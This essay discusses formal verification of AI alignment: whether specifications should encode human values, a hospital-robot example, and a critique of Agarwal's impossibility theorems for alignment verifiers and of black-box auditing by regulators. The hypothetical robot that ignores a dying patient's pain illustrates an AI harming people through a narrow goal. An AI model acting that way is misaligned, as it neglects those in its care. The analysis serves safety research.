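Some engineers who specialize in formal verification question, partly on philosophical grounds, whether a specification should be written at the level of human values. Life has many layers, from cells to organisms to societies, and they see no obvious reason why individual humans should be the layer that supplies the values. The question is easy to answer for a hospital, which exists to treat people, but harder for an AI system that might shape the distant future.

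One practical argument is that verification projects are most likely to go wrong when the specification is complicated. A specification with 20 separate concerns has 190 pairs of concerns that might interact, and the proof may have to deal with each pair. Human values didn't evolve to be easy to write down as code, so we should expect them to be about as hard to specify as anything.

Engineers can sometimes remove a complicated definition from a theorem by proving something larger. To prove that a program written in C works, they need a formal definition of C, which is long and easy to get wrong. If they also verify the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, and the processor itself, the final theorem describes only the signals that go in and out of the machine. The definition of C is then used only inside the proof, so a mistake in it either makes the larger proof fail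 or makes no difference to the result.

By analogy, an AI system might build its own model of human values to achieve some simpler goal, and the top-level specification wouldn't have to mention people. This requires a goal that is simple to state and that people would accept as the whole aim. Suppose the hospital's goal is for as many patients as possible to go home alive. The robot may learn what patients want because cooperative patients recover faster, and a mistake in its model won't matter if they recover anyway. But relieving a dying patient's pain contributes nothing to this goal, so the robot could ignore her. Unlike C, pain can't be treated as an internal detail, because people care about it for its own sake.

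### Does Rice's theorem rule out proof?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, claims that no verifier can have all of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: its running time grows only moderately with the size of the system.

The argument assumes that alignment already has a mathematical definition, so it concerns the difficulty of checking a specification and not of writing one.

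Agarwal's first theorem rests on Rice's theorem for systems that can run any computer program and on NP-hardness for ordinary neural networks, limits like those Nayebi and Großmann describe. Agarwal accepts that only NP-hardness strictly applies to today's language models, because they have limited memory and precision. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a similar result about systems that verify themselves.

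These results rule out a verifier that is right about every system, but engineers can still design one robot so that a proof is easy to find. The hospital only needs a proof for the robot it uses, so it doesn't matter if the verifier would reject other safe robots. The theorem is a reason not to train a large model without planning for verification and then expect to find a proof, since that model may be one of the hard cases.

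The second theorem is supposed to show that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, even without the first problem. Agarwal illustrates it with a system with one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Given a number *x*, the system outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only when *x* is between these values. A verifier that never tries an *x* in that gap can't tell them apart, and any finite number of trials leaves some such gap untested.

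This is correct for a verifier that can only choose inputs and look at outputs. But under Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, so it could read θ and check whether it is at most 0.05. That verifier is sound and complete, and it is fast because it makes only one comparison. The proof of the second theorem relies on a restriction that isn't in the definition.

Agarwal's experiment also uses a method that isn't restricted in this way. The aim was to verify that a small network's output stays at or above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method uses the network's parameters to calculate a lower bound on the output for a whole box of inputs, which covers infinitely many inputs without trying any of them. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but its lower bound for the full region was only 0.0002, too low to certify it. The method failed there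 because its bounds get looser as the box grows, so the failure doesn't confirm the theorem about finite trials. The property may also have been false in part of the region, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

The second theorem is more relevant to outsiders. It applies to a regulator who can only send questions to a company's chatbot and read the answers. No finite number of good answers can prove that the chatbot will behave well on every other question. To establish that, the regulator would need either access to the system itself or a proof from the company, together with good evidence that the proof describes the chatbot people actually use.
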